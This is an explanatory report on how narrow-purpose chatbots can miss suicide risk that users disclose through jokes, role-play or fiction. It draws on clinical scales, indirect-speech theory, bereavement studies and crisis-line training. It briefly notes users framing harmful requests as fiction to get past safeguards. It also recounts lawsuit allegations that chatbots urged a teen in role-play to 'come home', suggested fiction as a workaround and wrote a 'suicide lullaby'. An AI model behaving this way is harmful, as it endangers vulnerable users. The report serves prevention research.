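# Recognising real danger behind jokes, fiction and off-topic play in narrow-purpose AI assistants

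## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A narrow-purpose assistant is a chatbot that a business deploys for one job, such as taking food orders, tracking parcels or tutoring algebra, and instructs to stay on that subject. People occasionally tell these assistants about dangers unrelated to the job, such as thoughts of suicide, a violent partner or chest pain. A risk disclosure is a message in which a person reveals, openly or not, that they or someone else may come to serious harm. Some risk disclosures have playful framing, meaning that the person presents them as a joke, hyperbole, fiction, role-play or an absurd aside, so that nobody has to take them literally. These disclosures are hard for the assistant to recognise because most playfully framed messages are harmless.

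In an invented example, a customer types into a pizza chain's chat window, "One large margherita for my last supper lol, no need to save leftovers."

The customer may be joking. People call a meal their last supper on the night before a diet or an exam, and someone who plans to finish a large pizza alone will leave no leftovers. The customer may also be in a low mood after a bad week, not thinking of dying but not much interested in tomorrow. Or the customer may intend to die that night and be saying goodbye to the only listener available, and the remark about leftovers is literally true. The wording fits all three readings. "Last supper" can be a stock phrase or a literal description of a final meal, and people add "lol" both to jokes and to soften things they mean. The customer doesn't mention wanting to die, so any danger in the message is implicit risk, which means danger that a reader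 has to infer.

Other dangers can also sound like jokes. A pupil who tells a homework bot that their father will murder them over a grade is usually exaggerating, but occasionally describing real violence at home.

*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 10,003 test prompts with indirect expressions of distress, sorts messages by intent into four groups: benign, general distress, non-suicidal self-injury (deliberate self-injury without a wish to die) and suicidal. Its example of a benign message is "Work is killing me today." The pizza order could be benign, distress or suicidal, and its text alone doesn't show which. The mental-health practitioners who reviewed these categories particularly stressed asking a follow-up question when a single message leaves the situation uncertain. The shortest form of follow-up is a check-in question, which asks directly whether the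 person is serious or safe.

### Hidden distress and hidden requests

Fiction also worries chatbot developers because a user may wrap a request for harmful content in a story, hoping that the model will supply what it would otherwise refuse. In its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) describes the underlying hazard as harm that an assistant causes simply by following instructions, for example by explaining how to self-harm. Developers guard against this by controlling the model's output. In a statement on teenage users, OpenAI says that by default the model should not give instructions for suicide, but should help an adult write a story that depicts one.

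That defence does not help the pizza customer, who has asked only for a pizza. The assistant has no harmful content to withhold, and refusing the order would protect nobody. To help, the assistant has to notice that the customer may be in danger.

Both problems can occur in one conversation. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites a writer's account of using role-play, while actively suicidal, to get past a chatbot's safeguards. A chatbot that only refuses the request does not respond to the person's distress. Recognising danger behind play means recognising hidden distress, whether or not the person also asks for something they should not have.

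### Why people chat with a bot built for one job

Off-topic talk to narrow-purpose assistants is common. *All Work and No Play* (Liao, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) studied a chatbot named Chip that answered questions about benefits, IT help and similar matters for 377 new employees of a large company over six weeks. Social talk made up 36% of the interaction logs. Drawing on earlier research, the paper attributes such talk to a wish to explore what the system can do, have some fun and get a sense of social contact. It also cites a study of Max, a museum-guide agent, in which small talk accounted for more than a third of visitors' questions.

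People also play with general chatbots. In *Interrogating AI*, Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2024) examined 372 posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum and found that 54% revolved around playful interactions, including jesting, challenging the system and trying to trick it. People post what amuses them, so the figure probably overstates how much of everyday use is play.

Sometimes a machine is the only company available. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) studied a robot that made small talk while it worked alongside people. One participant, imagining doing the same repetitive job every day, said they would rather chat with a person but would talk to the robot if they had no one else to talk to.

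People go off-topic for many harmless reasons, so an off-topic remark is weak evidence of danger. Its tone is also hard to read. Liao and colleagues caution that small talk or insults aimed at a bot may not carry the intention they would carry between people. Someone testing how the bot reacts can type the same shocking line as someone who means it. OpenAI, writing about ChatGPT in May 2026, described signals of risk as sometimes subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation.

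### How a narrow-purpose assistant is built

A business typically builds a narrow-purpose assistant on a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which it rents from a developer. The business then writes a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the customer's first message. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, uses the example of Eva, a bot for a fictional car insurer. Eva's system prompt contains a persona, facts about the insurer, sample conversations and five rules. The rules limit Eva to the types of insurance the insurer offers and forbid speculation about future products, unauthorised promises and any mention of competitors.

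A scope filter is the rule or classifier that turns away requests outside the assistant's subject. It can be a line in the system prompt or a separate program. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) built a separate classifier that takes the system prompt *S* and the user's message *U* and returns a probability *p* between 0 and 1 that *U* is irrelevant to the scope that *S* sets. The business picks a threshold, and when *p* exceeds it the assistant refuses or steers the user back. Lowering the threshold blocks more off-topic messages but also turns away more legitimate customers. Ready-made filters include OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, which comes with a sample configuration for an online shop's support desk that triggers at a confidence of 0.7, and NVIDIA's *Topic Control*, which uses a dedicated model.

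A scope filter can catch harmful requests as well as off-topic ones. When Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from three test collections with the system prompts of specialised bots, one of their classifiers flagged between 86% and 99% of the requests as off-topic. But a scope filter only turns messages away, which is reasonable when someone requests something harmful but a poor response to a person who has just disclosed danger.

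A crisis check is a rule, classifier or model judgement that looks for danger in a conversation. Anthropic runs one on Claude.ai, its chat site. A small model scans active conversations and flags possible suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent. It also flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm, without having to determine whether they reflect real danger. A flag brings up a banner with crisis resources (a helpline, text line or other contact for human support).

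That banner is part of Claude.ai, so a pizza chain that runs its own chat window has to arrange its own check and may not have done so. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a toolkit for developers, lists content moderation and off-topic detection as separate items to configure. Saltz and Leibowicz note that Meta, which publishes the Llama models, lets developers decide whether to enable protections such as blocking and banners. In the guide that introduces Eva, Anthropic recommends a longer list of safeguards for support bots. They cover invented facts, contractual commitments, attempts to break the model's rules, competitors' names and personal data, but not customers in danger.

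Without a separate check, the only protection is what the general model learned in training. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that when there is a risk to human life, the model should refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if it can say no more than that. A deploying business cannot remove this default, but it helps only if the model recognises the risk, and playful framing makes that difficult.

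The last component is a handoff to staff. In a freeCodeCamp tutorial on support bots, every conversation ends with an answer, a polite refusal of an off-topic question, or escalation to a human. Anthropic suggests that a support bot should get at least 95% of escalations right and typically resolve 70 to 80% of enquiries without a human. Eva's fictional employer keeps office hours from nine to five on weekdays, so no staff would be available to take over when a customer writes at midnight.

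The scope filter lets the pizza order through because it is a valid order, and a system prompt like Eva's has no instruction that applies. Unless a crisis check or the model's own judgement picks up on the farewell, the assistant confirms one large margherita. If the customer had sent the farewell without the order, a scope filter placed first might have rejected the message before any crisis check ran.

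### Degrees of suicidal risk

Clinicians grade suicidal risk with structured scales, and several of the datasets that researchers use to test chatbots borrow their grades from one of these, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). According to *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, a systematic review, the scale has 18 items in four sections. The section that the datasets borrow rates the severity of ideation in five steps:

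1. a wish to be dead
2. non-specific active suicidal thoughts
3. suicidal thoughts with a method
4. suicidal intent
5. suicidal intent with a plan

The remaining sections cover the intensity of the thoughts (including how often they occur and how far the person can control them), what the person has done, and how lethal any attempt was. Non-suicidal self-injury appears under behaviour, not among the five steps.

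The interview starts with the two mildest steps. *High depression symptomatology and mental pain characterize suicidal psychiatric patients*, a clinical study that used the scale, gives "I wish I were dead" and "I have thought about killing myself" as examples of their wording. A positive response leads to three more items, on method, intent and plan. *Assessment of acute and non-acute suicide crisis symptoms*, a Korean validation study that used the scale's short screening version, counted a score of 4 or more as high risk.

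Tan and colleagues adapt these steps to single messages. They put a past attempt on the highest level, give non-suicidal self-injury its own three levels, and stress that a label describes the evidence in the text and does not establish anyone's clinical state. This caution is necessary because a clinician using the Columbia scale asks questions and rates the answers, whereas someone labelling the pizza order has no answers to rate. The person who wrote the order could be at step 5 even if the text does not clearly meet the criteria for step 1.

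Even with answers, the grades predict poorly. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people move towards crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation, so a person rated low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never voiced, while a person rated high-risk may no longer be in acute distress. Most AI systems also have no access to past behaviour, the strongest predictor. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. A danger is therefore "real" if the person is truly at risk of serious harm, even if the harm would not have followed.

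### Two errors and four measures

An assistant that looks for danger can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm treats a harmless message as a sign of danger, as when a pizza-ordering assistant gives a suicide helpline number to a customer who is only starting a diet tomorrow. A missed crisis treats a real disclosure of risk as harmless. For example, the assistant might answer a suicidal customer's goodbye with an estimated delivery time.

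Suppose that a crisis check runs on 100,000 conversations, of which 100 contain real danger. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 90 | 10 (missed crises) | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 (false alarms) | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Four measures summarise such a table.

- The base rate is the share of all conversations that contain real danger: 100 / 100,000, or 0.1%.
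- Sensitivity is the share of real risk disclosures that the check flags: 90 / 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that the check leaves unflagged: 98,901 / 99,900, or 99%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that contain real danger: 90 / 1,089, or about 8%.

Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

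The check in the table correctly clears about 99% of harmless conversations, yet roughly eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms because the base rate of danger is so low. The best scope filter that Chua and colleagues trained reached 99% precision and recall on artificial examples divided about evenly between on-topic and off-topic messages, which implies a specificity of about 99% too. If 36% of messages were off-topic, the share of social talk in Chip's logs, about 98% of that filter's flags would be correct. For a crisis check with the same recall and specificity, looking for something present in 0.1% of conversations, only about 9% of flags would be correct. A business therefore cannot expect its crisis check to be as precise as its scope filter. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what follows a flag, since a check-in question disturbs a joking customer far less than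 a visit from the police.

There are published estimates of how rare these conversations are for general chatbots. OpenAI calls conversations that raise safety concerns, such as suicidal thinking, extremely rare. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025) reports the company's estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show clear signs that they may be planning or intending suicide, and that 0.05% of messages express suicidal thoughts or intent, whether openly or indirectly. The first figure is a share of users and the second a share of messages, so neither measures the proportion of conversations affected.

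A pizza bot's rate could well be lower, because people come to it for food. At 10 dangerous conversations in 100,000, the same check would find 9 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Estimates like OpenAI's may also undercount playful disclosures in particular, because an indicator has to be recognisable to be counted, and a farewell that passes for a joke is likely to be classed as harmless.

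## What people in danger have said as a joke or a story

Some people who killed themselves had joked about it beforehand, and the relatives or friends who heard the jokes often let them pass. Such remarks appear in interviews with bereaved people and now also in chat logs. Older work on play and indirect speech helps explain why someone in danger might joke about it, and why a listener might take it as only a joke.

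### How a joke can carry a serious message

In the 1950s the anthropologist Gregory Bateson watched young monkeys at a San Francisco zoo play at fighting. Their nips resembled bites, yet neither animal reacted as it would to an attack. In "A Theory of Play and Fantasy" (1955), Bateson argued that the monkeys must have been exchanging a signal that meant "this is play". The nip stood for a bite but did not mean what a bite would mean. In a typed message, a "lol" can similarly signal that the words beside it should not have their usual consequences. Bateson also described games, found in initiation rites, in which the participants are unsure whether they are playing. A customer who orders a pizza for their "last supper lol" leaves the reader similarly unsure whether the customer is joking.

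The sociologist Erving Goffman developed the idea in *Frame Analysis* (1974) by distinguishing "keying" from "fabrication". In keying, people model one activity on another and everyone involved understands the difference, as when boxers spar or a couple rehearse their wedding. In fabrication, some of those present give the others a false idea of what is going on. Someone who jokes about dying because they find it funny is keying, while someone who has decided to die and jokes so that a friend will stop worrying is fabricating. Both can use the same words, and a person who is still undecided may not know which they are doing.

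In "Negotiating the Serious Import of Humor" (1969), Joan Emerson, a sociologist who had done fieldwork in a hospital, described patients and staff joking about subjects they were not supposed to discuss openly, such as death. Because a joke officially does not count, a patient can mention dying without taking responsibility for raising it. The listener can laugh and change the subject, or answer seriously. If the joker goes along with a serious answer, the two have in effect agreed to discuss the subject, though either can still back out by insisting that it was only a joke.

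On Emerson's account, the listener's reply helps settle what the joke meant. The reply does not change whether the joker is in danger, but it affects whether the two can talk about the danger. An assistant that answers the last-supper order with only a delivery time has accepted it as a joke. If it also asks whether the customer is all right, it offers to take the remark seriously, and the customer can still laugh the question off. Emerson described how such exchanges work and did not count how often a joke concealed real distress, so her account supports asking but does not show how often a business should ask.

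### Why a hint can be safer than a plain statement

Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, modelled mathematically why people hint. Their main example is a driver who has run a red light and is wondering whether to bribe the police officer, without knowing whether the officer is corrupt or honest. Let the costs of the bribe, the ticket and an arrest for bribery be *c*₀, *c*₁ and *c*₂, where *c*₀ < *c*₁ < *c*₂. Let *q* be the share of officers who are honest, and *d* the directness of what the driver says. A corrupt officer takes the bribe once *d* passes a threshold *d*₁, but an honest officer makes an arrest only once *d* passes a higher threshold, *d*₂.

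| What the driver says | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Driver's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or something too vague (*d* below *d*₁) | Ticket | Ticket | *c*₁ |
| A hint (*d* between *d*₁ and *d*₂) | Bribe | Ticket | *q c*₁ + (1 − *q*) *c*₀ |
| A plain offer (*d* above *d*₂) | Bribe | Arrest | *q c*₂ + (1 − *q*) *c*₀ |

Hinting at a bribe costs the least on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bribe is $50, the ticket is $200, an arrest costs $5,000, and half of all officers are honest. Saying nothing then costs $200, while offering the bribe openly costs an average of $2,525 and hinting at it costs an average of $125.

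An honest police officer lets a driver's hint at a bribe go because innocent drivers say the same things, so an arrest might not stand up in court. Pinker and colleagues regard this overlap as part of what makes speech indirect. Similarly, a joke about dying can conceal that the speaker is in danger only because people who aren't in danger make it too.

The paper is about bribes, threats and sexual advances, so its model needs some adapting to apply to suicide. A person who admits to suicidal thoughts risks ridicule, a frightened family or a police visit, and may want help only from someone who will not react in those ways. A joke can serve that purpose if only a sympathetic listener acts on it. In the model, hinting helps the speaker only when the receptive listener reacts to less direct wording than the hostile one does. If the receptive listener's threshold, *d*₁, rises to the hostile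 listener's, *d*₂, the middle row of the table disappears and a hint gains the speaker nothing. Hinting likewise gains users nothing when an assistant responds only to explicit statements of suicidal intent.

Pinker and colleagues also describe speakers who test a listener with increasingly direct remarks. Their driver mentions the beautiful morning, then expresses admiration for the police, and eventually asks whether they could settle the matter there. A person in danger may do something similar. Their first joke would then be the vaguest, and they might stop trying if they get a flat reply.

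*The alignment model of indirect communication* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025) models speakers who do not know what their listener thinks. A speaker who is thrilled by an election result may call it "interesting", which makes it easier to back down if the listener is dismayed. *Communication and deniability* points out that a speaker can always deny an implied meaning in theory, but that some denials are much more believable than others. "I was only joking" is easier to believe after a joke about a last supper than after a joke that names a date.

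A person may put despair into a story or an image because it is the most accurate description they can find, rather than to be able to deny it later. *Suicide as slow death* (Chandler and Wright, 2023) describes arts-based discussion groups with 14 people in Scotland affected by suicide in different ways. The participants kept returning to two metaphors, reaching "the point" and being on "the edge", to explain how suicide comes about. The researchers had chosen creative methods partly because plain language can be inadequate for this subject.

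### What bereaved relatives and friends remember

Evidence that people in danger speak in jokes or stories comes largely from psychological autopsies, in which researchers reconstruct the period before a suicide by interviewing people who knew the person and sometimes by reading notes and medical records.

Hofmann and Wagner (2023), in *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide*, interviewed 15 women in Germany who had lost a brother, son, partner or father to suicide three to twelve months earlier. Five recalled the man expressing suicidal thoughts directly, although none of them had heard a plan. Three recalled indirect announcements, and seven said he had never talked about suicide. The abstract states that the men communicated their thoughts "mainly indirectly", but in these interviews more women recalled direct statements than indirect ones.

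One of the three indirect cases was a joke. A young man used to say that he would kill himself if he had not achieved certain things by 25, and that his mother should not expect grandchildren from him. She told the interviewer that the family shared "a very macabre sense of humor". He would laugh and ask her whether she really believed it, and she did not. This is close to the negotiation that Emerson described, except that the son both raised the subject and offered the harmless reading, so his mother only had to agree.

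Relatives also discounted what they heard for reasons other than joking. One woman in the same study had repeatedly heard direct statements about suicide but never took them entirely seriously. Thirteen of the 15 had noticed a change in the man's behaviour, but only two thought at the time that it might point to suicide. Some of the men seemed more relaxed and cheerful in their last days, which their families took for recovery.

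For *Gender differences in suicide-related communication of young suicide victims* (2021), Balt, Mérelle and colleagues analysed interviews with 54 parents and 19 peers of 35 people under 20, 18 girls and 17 boys, who died by suicide in the Netherlands in 2017. The boys rarely disclosed suicidal thoughts directly. Instead, they asked about death or reincarnation, said they were never going to be old, or made jokes about dying that seemed random at the time. When one boy's parents were going shopping and asked if he needed anything, he named an object he could use to kill himself, and they believed he was joking.

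Six of the 17 boys had spoken unequivocally about suicidal thoughts or plans in the years before they died, compared with 15 of the 18 girls. Relatives of the boys said they had struggled to judge how serious the remarks were, because these were isolated and sometimes vague or darkly funny. Relatives of the girls did not mention this difficulty. Relatives asked follow-up questions in 14 of the girls' cases. In seven of the boys' cases, despite several warning remarks or acts, relatives said nothing, asked little, avoided the conversation, told the boy he was responsible for himself or, as they later saw it, played the matter down.

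Comparing the boys with the girls cannot show whether the boys were asked fewer follow-up questions because they joked. Balt and colleagues think that vague communication made support less likely, but the girls' families also had other reasons to ask. Thirteen of the girls had harmed themselves deliberately, compared with five of the boys, and relatives treated self-harm as a strong reason to start a conversation. More of the girls also had a psychiatric diagnosis.

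In the same study, at least 13 girls had described their suicidal thoughts explicitly in writing or drawing, including in diaries, online posts and fiction about dying. The paper does not give the number who wrote fiction, but it shows that some young people put real suicidal thoughts into invented stories well before chatbots could help write them.

Friends heard similar things. For *Communication and interpretation of emotional distress*, Sweeney, Owens and Malone interviewed 15 Irish men aged 19 to 30 who had each lost a male friend to suicide in the previous five years. One remembered a friend with a "very morbid sense of humour" who, up to a year before he died, said he wanted a karaoke wake and joked about giving his things away. The interviewee put this down to eccentricity. Hofmann and Wagner's interviewees described men who did give away belongings shortly before their deaths, so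 the joke looks like a plan in hindsight. At the time it would have sounded ordinary, because many people in no danger choose the music for their funerals.

Listeners also discounted what they heard when the speaker was drunk. A man in the Irish study recalled that when a drunken friend rambled about ending it all, the group told the friend to shut up and put it down to "drunk talk". Young men in these interviews said they could talk about serious matters only over a few pints, so they disclosed distress when their friends were least inclined to believe it. Playful framing creates a similar problem, because a joke makes it possible to mention a subject but also makes it easy for the listener to ignore it.

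### Why the people closest missed it

In *Recognising and responding to suicidal crisis within family and social networks*, Owens, Owen and colleagues (2011) studied the listeners' side of these exchanges most closely. They interviewed 31 relatives, partners, friends and colleagues of 14 people in England and Wales, 12 of them men, who had died by suicide aged 18 to 34. None of the 14 had been in contact with specialist mental health services in their last year.

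Some of the young men had played the clown and joked about their problems in the pub, which suggested to others that the problems did not trouble them. One had told a friend several times that he was going to kill himself, but always "with a smile" and with no more emotion than a greeting. The friend was not convinced because the manner did not fit the words. In messages to a chatbot, a "haha" or a laughing emoji can give the same impression as the smile.

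Nearly all the informants could name warning signs in retrospect, but they also described many "countersigns", the researchers' term for behaviour that suggested there was no cause for alarm. The person went to work, laughed and joked as usual, made plans and told their mother that they were fine. Owens and colleagues suggest that some of this was meant to prevent anyone from intervening, some was a brave effort to carry on, and some reflected real indecision, with the person planning for the future while also preparing to die. So ordering a pizza, or asking for extra olives, doesn't prove that a remark about a last supper was a joke.

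Other obstacles arose from the relationship. Parents had grown used to small changes. Partners felt that loving someone meant trusting their reassurances. Several people feared that the wrong words would drive the person away or push them into suicide, and some had fixed ideas about who was "the suicidal type". A pizza-ordering assistant has no marriage or friendship to protect, so these reasons for keeping quiet do not apply to it. But it also has almost no information about the customer, and even these families, who could compare the strange remark with years of ordinary behaviour, misread it.

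Owen, Belam and colleagues (2012), in *Suicide communication events*, connect these interviews with the theory of indirect speech. They analysed 14 suicides from the same three regions, and most of the researchers had also worked on the earlier paper, so the two are best read as one body of evidence. They start from "face", the standing that people try to preserve in front of one another. Talking about suicide threatens the face of both speaker and listener, so people used ambiguous, humorous or euphemistic remarks, and listeners often could not tell what they meant. This usually led to a misunderstanding that closed the subject and made further help less likely. This fits Emerson's account, with the listener's reply ending the negotiation early.

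All these interviews took place after the death, and knowing the outcome changes what people remember. Owens and colleagues warn that bereaved people search their memories for missed clues and read significance into small things, which would inflate the number of remarks counted as warnings. Bereaved people may also feel accused of having failed and so stress how confusing the signals were, which would exaggerate how well jokes disguised the warnings. To limit overcounting, Balt and colleagues counted only explicit communication for most of each young person's life and included implicit signs only from the last months.

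The studies also disagree on how many people say anything at all. Balt and colleagues cite earlier research on young people in which the proportion who had communicated suicidal thoughts ranged from 5% to 85%, probably because the studies differed in definition and quality. *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults*, which examined the medical records of everyone under 25 who died by suicide in Sweden in one year, found that 13% had communicated suicidal plans. That figure covers only plans that reached a medical record, so it would not include a joke made at home.

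### Self-mocking humour in surveys

Surveys of living people avoid the problem of hindsight. Researchers ask people how they usually joke and whether they have been thinking about suicide, then look for a connection.

Drake and Sears (2023), in *Do humour styles moderate the association between hopelessness and suicide ideation?*, analysed answers from 424 adults in the United States and Canada and 168 students at a Canadian university. Their questionnaire distinguishes four styles of humour. Affiliative humour builds friendships, self-enhancing humour keeps the joker's spirits up, aggressive humour puts others down, and self-defeating humour puts the joker down to make others laugh. The table shows how strongly each style correlated with suicidal ideation over the previous two weeks. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means there is a perfect one.

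| Humour style | Adults | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defeating | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Aggressive | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Affiliative | −0.43 | 0.00 |
| Self-enhancing | −0.01 | −0.19 |

Self-defeating humour was the only style with a clear positive correlation with suicidal thinking among both adults and students. Affiliative humour was linked to less suicidal thinking among adults but not among students. Among adults who felt hopeless, those who used more humour to cheer themselves up had more suicidal thoughts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The adults were an unusual group, since about 60% of those recruited had qualified by reporting recent thoughts of self-harm.

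Lee, Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of humor expression on suicidal ideation among adolescents*, surveyed 1,551 junior high school pupils in Taiwan, 30% of whom had thought about ending their lives at least once in the past month. They used a statistical model to split the association between humour and suicidal ideation into a direct part and a part that ran through depressed and positive mood. Self-deprecating humour had a total effect of 0.419, of which 0.100 was direct. The rest ran through mood, chiefly because pupils who mocked themselves more were also more depressed. Witty humour had a total effect of −0.296, meaning that pupils who used it more reported less suicidal thinking. The pupils answered all the questions at one sitting, so these "effects" are statistical associations and do not show that the jokes caused the thoughts.

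These correlations are respectable by the standards of psychology, but they do not make a joke a reliable warning of danger. The questionnaires measure a habit across many situations, whereas an assistant sees one message. They also cover self-mockery in general. One item is about getting carried away in putting oneself down to make family or friends laugh, which someone could do with stories about their cooking. Neither survey measured jokes about one's own death.

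The size of the correlation is a further obstacle. Suppose that self-defeating humour and suicidal thinking both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.39, the higher of Drake and Sears's two figures. Suppose also that a check flagged the tenth of people who mock themselves most, in order to find the 1% of the population with the most severe suicidal thoughts. About 4% of the people flagged would belong to that group, four times the rate in the whole population. The other 96% would be false alarms, and the check would miss about 60% of the people it was looking for. Real scores do not follow a bell curve, since more than half the participants in both of Drake and Sears's groups reported no suicidal thoughts, but the calculation gives a fair idea of how poorly a correlation of this size predicts any one person's suicidal thinking.

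### Chat records from four deaths

Chat logs record exactly what a person wrote and, unlike a relative's memory, how the chatbot replied. Parts of such logs have become public after four deaths. All four people were using general or companion chatbots, often for months, and the play or fiction took a different form in each case.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of role-play with a Character.AI chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In their last exchange he asked what she would say if he could "come home" to her right away, and the chatbot, in character, urged him to do so. Within the role-play the phrase meant a reunion of lovers, but he then killed himself, so it evidently also meant dying. A list of dangerous words would not have caught the line. But he had told the same chatbot in an earlier conversation that he thought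 about killing himself, so anyone reading the whole record had a reason to ask what he meant by coming home.

The logs show what he and the chatbot wrote, but not why he died. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, alleging that the product's design had drawn him into a harmful dependence and contributed to his death. A federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 she and the companies told the court that they had agreed to settle, so the case ended without a trial on what caused the death.

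Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, he discussed suicide with ChatGPT over several months, often openly, and presented some of his requests as material for fiction. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT had brought up fiction as an acceptable purpose. If so, ChatGPT supplied the fictional framing and he adopted it, a possibility that accounts of hidden meaning tend to overlook.

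The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. On that account, the software detected the danger despite the story, and the failure was in how the company responded to the flags. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that the complaint quoted selectively, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its protections. Each side has chosen excerpts that support its case, and the published portions cannot show how often a fictional purpose changed the reply. Controlled tests can better measure this.

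Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died in February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, found her ChatGPT conversations months later and described them that August in a *New York Times* essay. Rottenberg had instructed ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry. Although Harry was fictional, she was describing her real plans when she wrote that she was going to kill herself after Thanksgiving and did not want to, because of what it would do to her family. Harry urged her to seek professional help. Reiley objects that the chatbot did no more than this, when a human therapist might have been obliged to act. Rottenberg also had a human therapist, but according to Reiley she had not told that therapist about her suicidal thoughts. An assistant that treated everything said in role-play as fiction would have dismissed her disclosure, which was the plainest in these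 four cases.

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man in Colorado, died in the autumn of 2025, and his mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. Her complaint alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death to him and reworked *Goodnight Moon*, a picture book he had loved as a child, into what the complaint calls a suicide lullaby. Saying goodnight to familiar things one by one can also be a way of saying goodbye to them, yet a parent could ask for nearly the same verses for a toddler. If the complaint reproduces the log faithfully, ChatGPT did write the text, but a court would have to decide whether it influenced Gordon, as the complaint alleges.

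In at least three of these cases, the person had also spoken plainly about suicide somewhere in the log, so a check of the whole conversation would not have had to interpret "come home" or a story on its own. Narrow-purpose assistants rarely have that context. A customer ordering a pizza may write only two or three messages, and the joke may be the only one that hints at danger.

### The missing count of harmless jokes

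Psychological autopsies and these chat records start from a death and look back, so they can show that a person in danger made a certain kind of joke, but not how many other people made the same joke and came to no harm.

How well a joke indicates danger depends largely on how often the same joke appears in harmless conversations. Suppose, using invented figures, that one conversation in 1,000 involves real danger, and that the person makes a last-supper joke in 5% of those. A million conversations would then include 1,000 dangerous ones, and 50 of those would contain the joke. The share of harmless conversations that contain it is unknown and could be almost anything.

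| Harmless conversations with the same joke | Harmless jokes | Share of all such jokes that signal danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | about 50 | about 50% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | about 1% |
| 5% | 49,950 | 0.1% |

In the top row, half of the jokes come from people in danger, so an assistant should take each one very seriously. In the bottom row, the joke is equally common in both groups, so hearing it leaves the probability of danger unchanged at one in 1,000. The 14 deaths that Owens and colleagues studied and the four chat logs are compatible with any of the three rows. Finding out which row is correct requires a collection of similar remarks from people who were in danger and people who were not.

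## How crisis lines and other call handlers treat jokes, pranks and hints

People who answer crisis lines do not know how many harmless callers make the same joke either, but they are trained to get around this by asking the caller what they meant.

### Treating a hint as an opening

LivingWorks, a Canadian company that sells suicide-prevention courses, calls ambiguous remarks "invitations". In LivingWorks' *Evidence in Support of the ASIST 11 Program* (2013), the term covers any words, feelings, physical clues or actions that should raise concern about suicide, whether direct or indirect. ASIST (Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training) is the company's two-day workshop, which more than a million people had taken by 2013. It teaches six steps:

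1. Explore invitations by noticing the remark and finding out more.
2. Ask about suicide directly, calmly and without judgement.
3. Hear the person's story, including anything that still connects them to life.
4. Support them in turning towards safety.
5. Develop a plan for keeping safe for now.
6. Confirm who will do what, and when.

The helper goes on to the third step only when both people agree that they are talking about suicide. If a pizza customer laughs and explains that their diet starts tomorrow, the helper would not go past the second step.

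LivingWorks cites an estimate that only a third to a half of people who die by suicide explicitly told relatives or health staff of their intent, so a helper who waits for a plain statement would miss the rest. Trainees also learn to set aside assumptions about who is likely to be at risk. Similar assumptions misled some of the families Owens and colleagues interviewed.

Shorter courses still teach people to ask directly about suicide, but leave most of the later work to someone else. The steps of safeTALK are Tell, Ask, Listen and KeepSafe, and LivingWorks' *safeTALK info sheet* says the course aims to overcome a common tendency to "miss, dismiss, and avoid" the subject. A card for LivingWorks Start, an online course, suggests responding to a hint by repeating what the person said, adding that people who say such things are sometimes thinking about suicide, and then asking, "Are you thinking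 about suicide?" This wording suits a joke because it explains why the helper is asking without accusing the person of hiding anything. The card also says people will be glad of the question even if suicide isn't the issue, but gives no evidence.

QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), which the psychologist Paul Quinnett created in the 1990s as a mental-health counterpart to CPR, also starts with a question. It teaches people to avoid phrasing that invites a denial, such as "You're not thinking of suicide, are you?" In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, McCabe and colleagues analysed recordings of British psychiatric appointments and found that clinicians phrased about three quarters of their questions on suicide negatively, as in "No thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients were more likely to deny suicidal thoughts when asked this way. Asking "Just joking,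 right?" would invite a denial in the same way.

### Whether asking can do harm

Many professionals worry that asking about suicide could plant the idea. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 170 German primary-care doctors in which 23% would not assess suicide risk in elderly depressed patients for fear of encouraging suicide. Knowing the evidence against this worry may not remove it. In *Practitioners' perspective*, a 2025 study of cancer-care staff, one participant dismissed the worry on a questionnaire but then voiced it in an interview.

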